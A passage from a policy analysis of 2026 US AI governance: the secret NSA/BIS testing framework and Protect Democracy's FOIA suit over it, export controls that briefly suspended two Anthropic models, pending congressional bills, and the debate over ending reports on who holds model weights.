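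Even on the generous reading, the framework would apply for 30 days, late in a model's development. Axios reported that officials had encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to public release. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), researcher Joe O'Brien warned that companies use their most capable models internally long before release, and may never release some of them. O'Brien wanted the NSA to assess those models too. Covering unreleased models matters even more for preventing theft than for testing, because a thief gains most from a model that nobody else can use yet.

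Trump also signed a national security memorandum on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. This help might well improve protection of the weights, since the NSA knows more about state hackers than any AI company does, but the memorandum does not require companies to report.

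### The lawsuit for the framework's text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent BIS and three other federal bodies a *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the administration set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". That goes a bit far, because a president needs little authority to accept help that companies offer freely. The criticism would be stronger if companies could not safely refuse.

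On 30 October the government declined to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this was despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

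The government cited FOIA's exemption for national security secrets, which covers only properly classified information. But Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. A judge would probably want to know whether officials classified it later or the official spoke imprecisely. For Exemption 3, the government relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, not on section 705(d) of the DPA. This suggests that it regards the framework as voluntary cooperation on cybersecurity rather than a study of industry under the DPA.

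The other records reveal more about custody. Twenty-eight of them are messages to AI developers naming trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had derived those names from confidential customer lists it had received. The White House therefore has lists of who may use certain models early, but these don't show who holds the weights, because a customer can send a model questions without having the file.

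*The Many Open Questions* (Adam Conner, 2026) raises further uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether companies in it may share their models with foreign governments. The second question would matter, for example, to a developer that gave a British testing agency a copy of its weights.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's memorandum. The group says BIS had never used its export-control power for a comparable purpose. The Next Web reported that the government acted after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. On 26 June officials let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5 again, and on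 30 June they lifted the controls on both models.

BIS was controlling who could use the models, and the public accounts don't mention any question about who held the weights. But a developer can obey such a directive only if it knows where its copies are running. If another cloud company also serves the model, the developer has to get that company to switch it off too. A current list of copies would have helped the officials who set the 90-minute deadline judge whether it was realistic and check that Anthropic had met it.

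The episode also affects how voluntary the framework is. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to limit its latest model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. Trump's June order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license, but a company that has watched BIS shut down a competitor's products in an afternoon may not feel free to decline a review. If an official asked such a company who held its weights, it would probably answer, though no law requires it to and no rule governs what happens to the answer afterward.

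### Bills in Congress

Congress has not replaced the rescinded reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service mentioned two proposals in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require some models to be evaluated before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, covers transparency and security testing of frontier models.

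By early December there were three larger proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. If their job included security as well as testing, they could find out how many engineers are able to copy the weights, which BIS could only ask about by letter. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

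The table compares the measures that governments have actually adopted.

| Measure | Must a developer say who holds the weights? | Must it say how it guards them? | Who is told | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Only for some copies sent abroad | Not generally | BIS | Criminal penalties, but BIS doesn't enforce it |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, in outline | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
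| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, in outline | The public | Up to $3 million for repeat violations, from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No, but it must keep its own register | Yes | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary code under a binding law, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| CAISI testing agreements | No known duty | No known duty | CAISI | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not in the order; the framework is secret | Not in the order; the framework is secret | Several federal agencies | Voluntary |
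| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | No known duty | No known duty | BIS | Binding until 30 June 2026 |

### Was it right to end the reports?

There are three main arguments for ending the reports. Companies and trade groups said the quarterly schedule was a burden, various critics said Biden had stretched a Korean War law, and others said computing power was a poor way to identify dangerous models. Trump wrote in June 2026 that his administration had encouraged investment by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

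The burden was small for companies of this size, even with a high estimate of the hours involved. The legal objection is stronger, and it was a good reason to ask Congress for a proper law. But Trump didn't ask Congress to replace the reports, and his administration later used export law against Anthropic at least as adventurously as Biden had used the DPA.

The NSA now decides which models to cover by testing what they can do, which is some success for critics of the computing threshold. Testing is a better way to decide which models need a review, but it doesn't help much with custody because it comes too late to cover the weights during training. The threshold's flaws were a reason to change it, not to stop asking about custody.

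Another argument for ending the reports is that nobody has shown publicly that the government did anything useful with the first set. The reports also collect sensitive details in one place, so it was safer not to have them if officials weren't going to use them. The Congressional Research Service raises the same security concern about the new framework, where model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could become a target for hackers.

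Saif Khan, the former Commerce adviser, complained that officials had done no preparatory work and thought the government suffered for it in June 2026. He called the resulting approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and far more damaging to companies than anything Biden had planned, according to The Next Web. Biden's export rule would have limited where weights could be sent, but his administration never tried to block a domestic release.

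Khan has an interest in defending the administration he worked for, and he was talking about preparation in general. The quarterly reports would not have produced a staff of model testers, but with them BIS employees would have spent the previous 18 months reading about the leading developers' tests and defenses, and would have known whom to call. They might still have restricted Anthropic's models, but probably not with 90 minutes' notice.

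People with no reason to defend Biden also support part of Khan's criticism. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the administration was probably overreacting, though he called its concerns entirely legitimate. Executives at leading AI companies told Politico that the case-by-case approach was worse than anything Biden had proposed, and one called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". SIIA, which had asked BIS in 2024 to collect less information, now wanted a formal process. Its head of global public policy, Paul Lekas, said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for one, which could take the form of an executive order or legislation.
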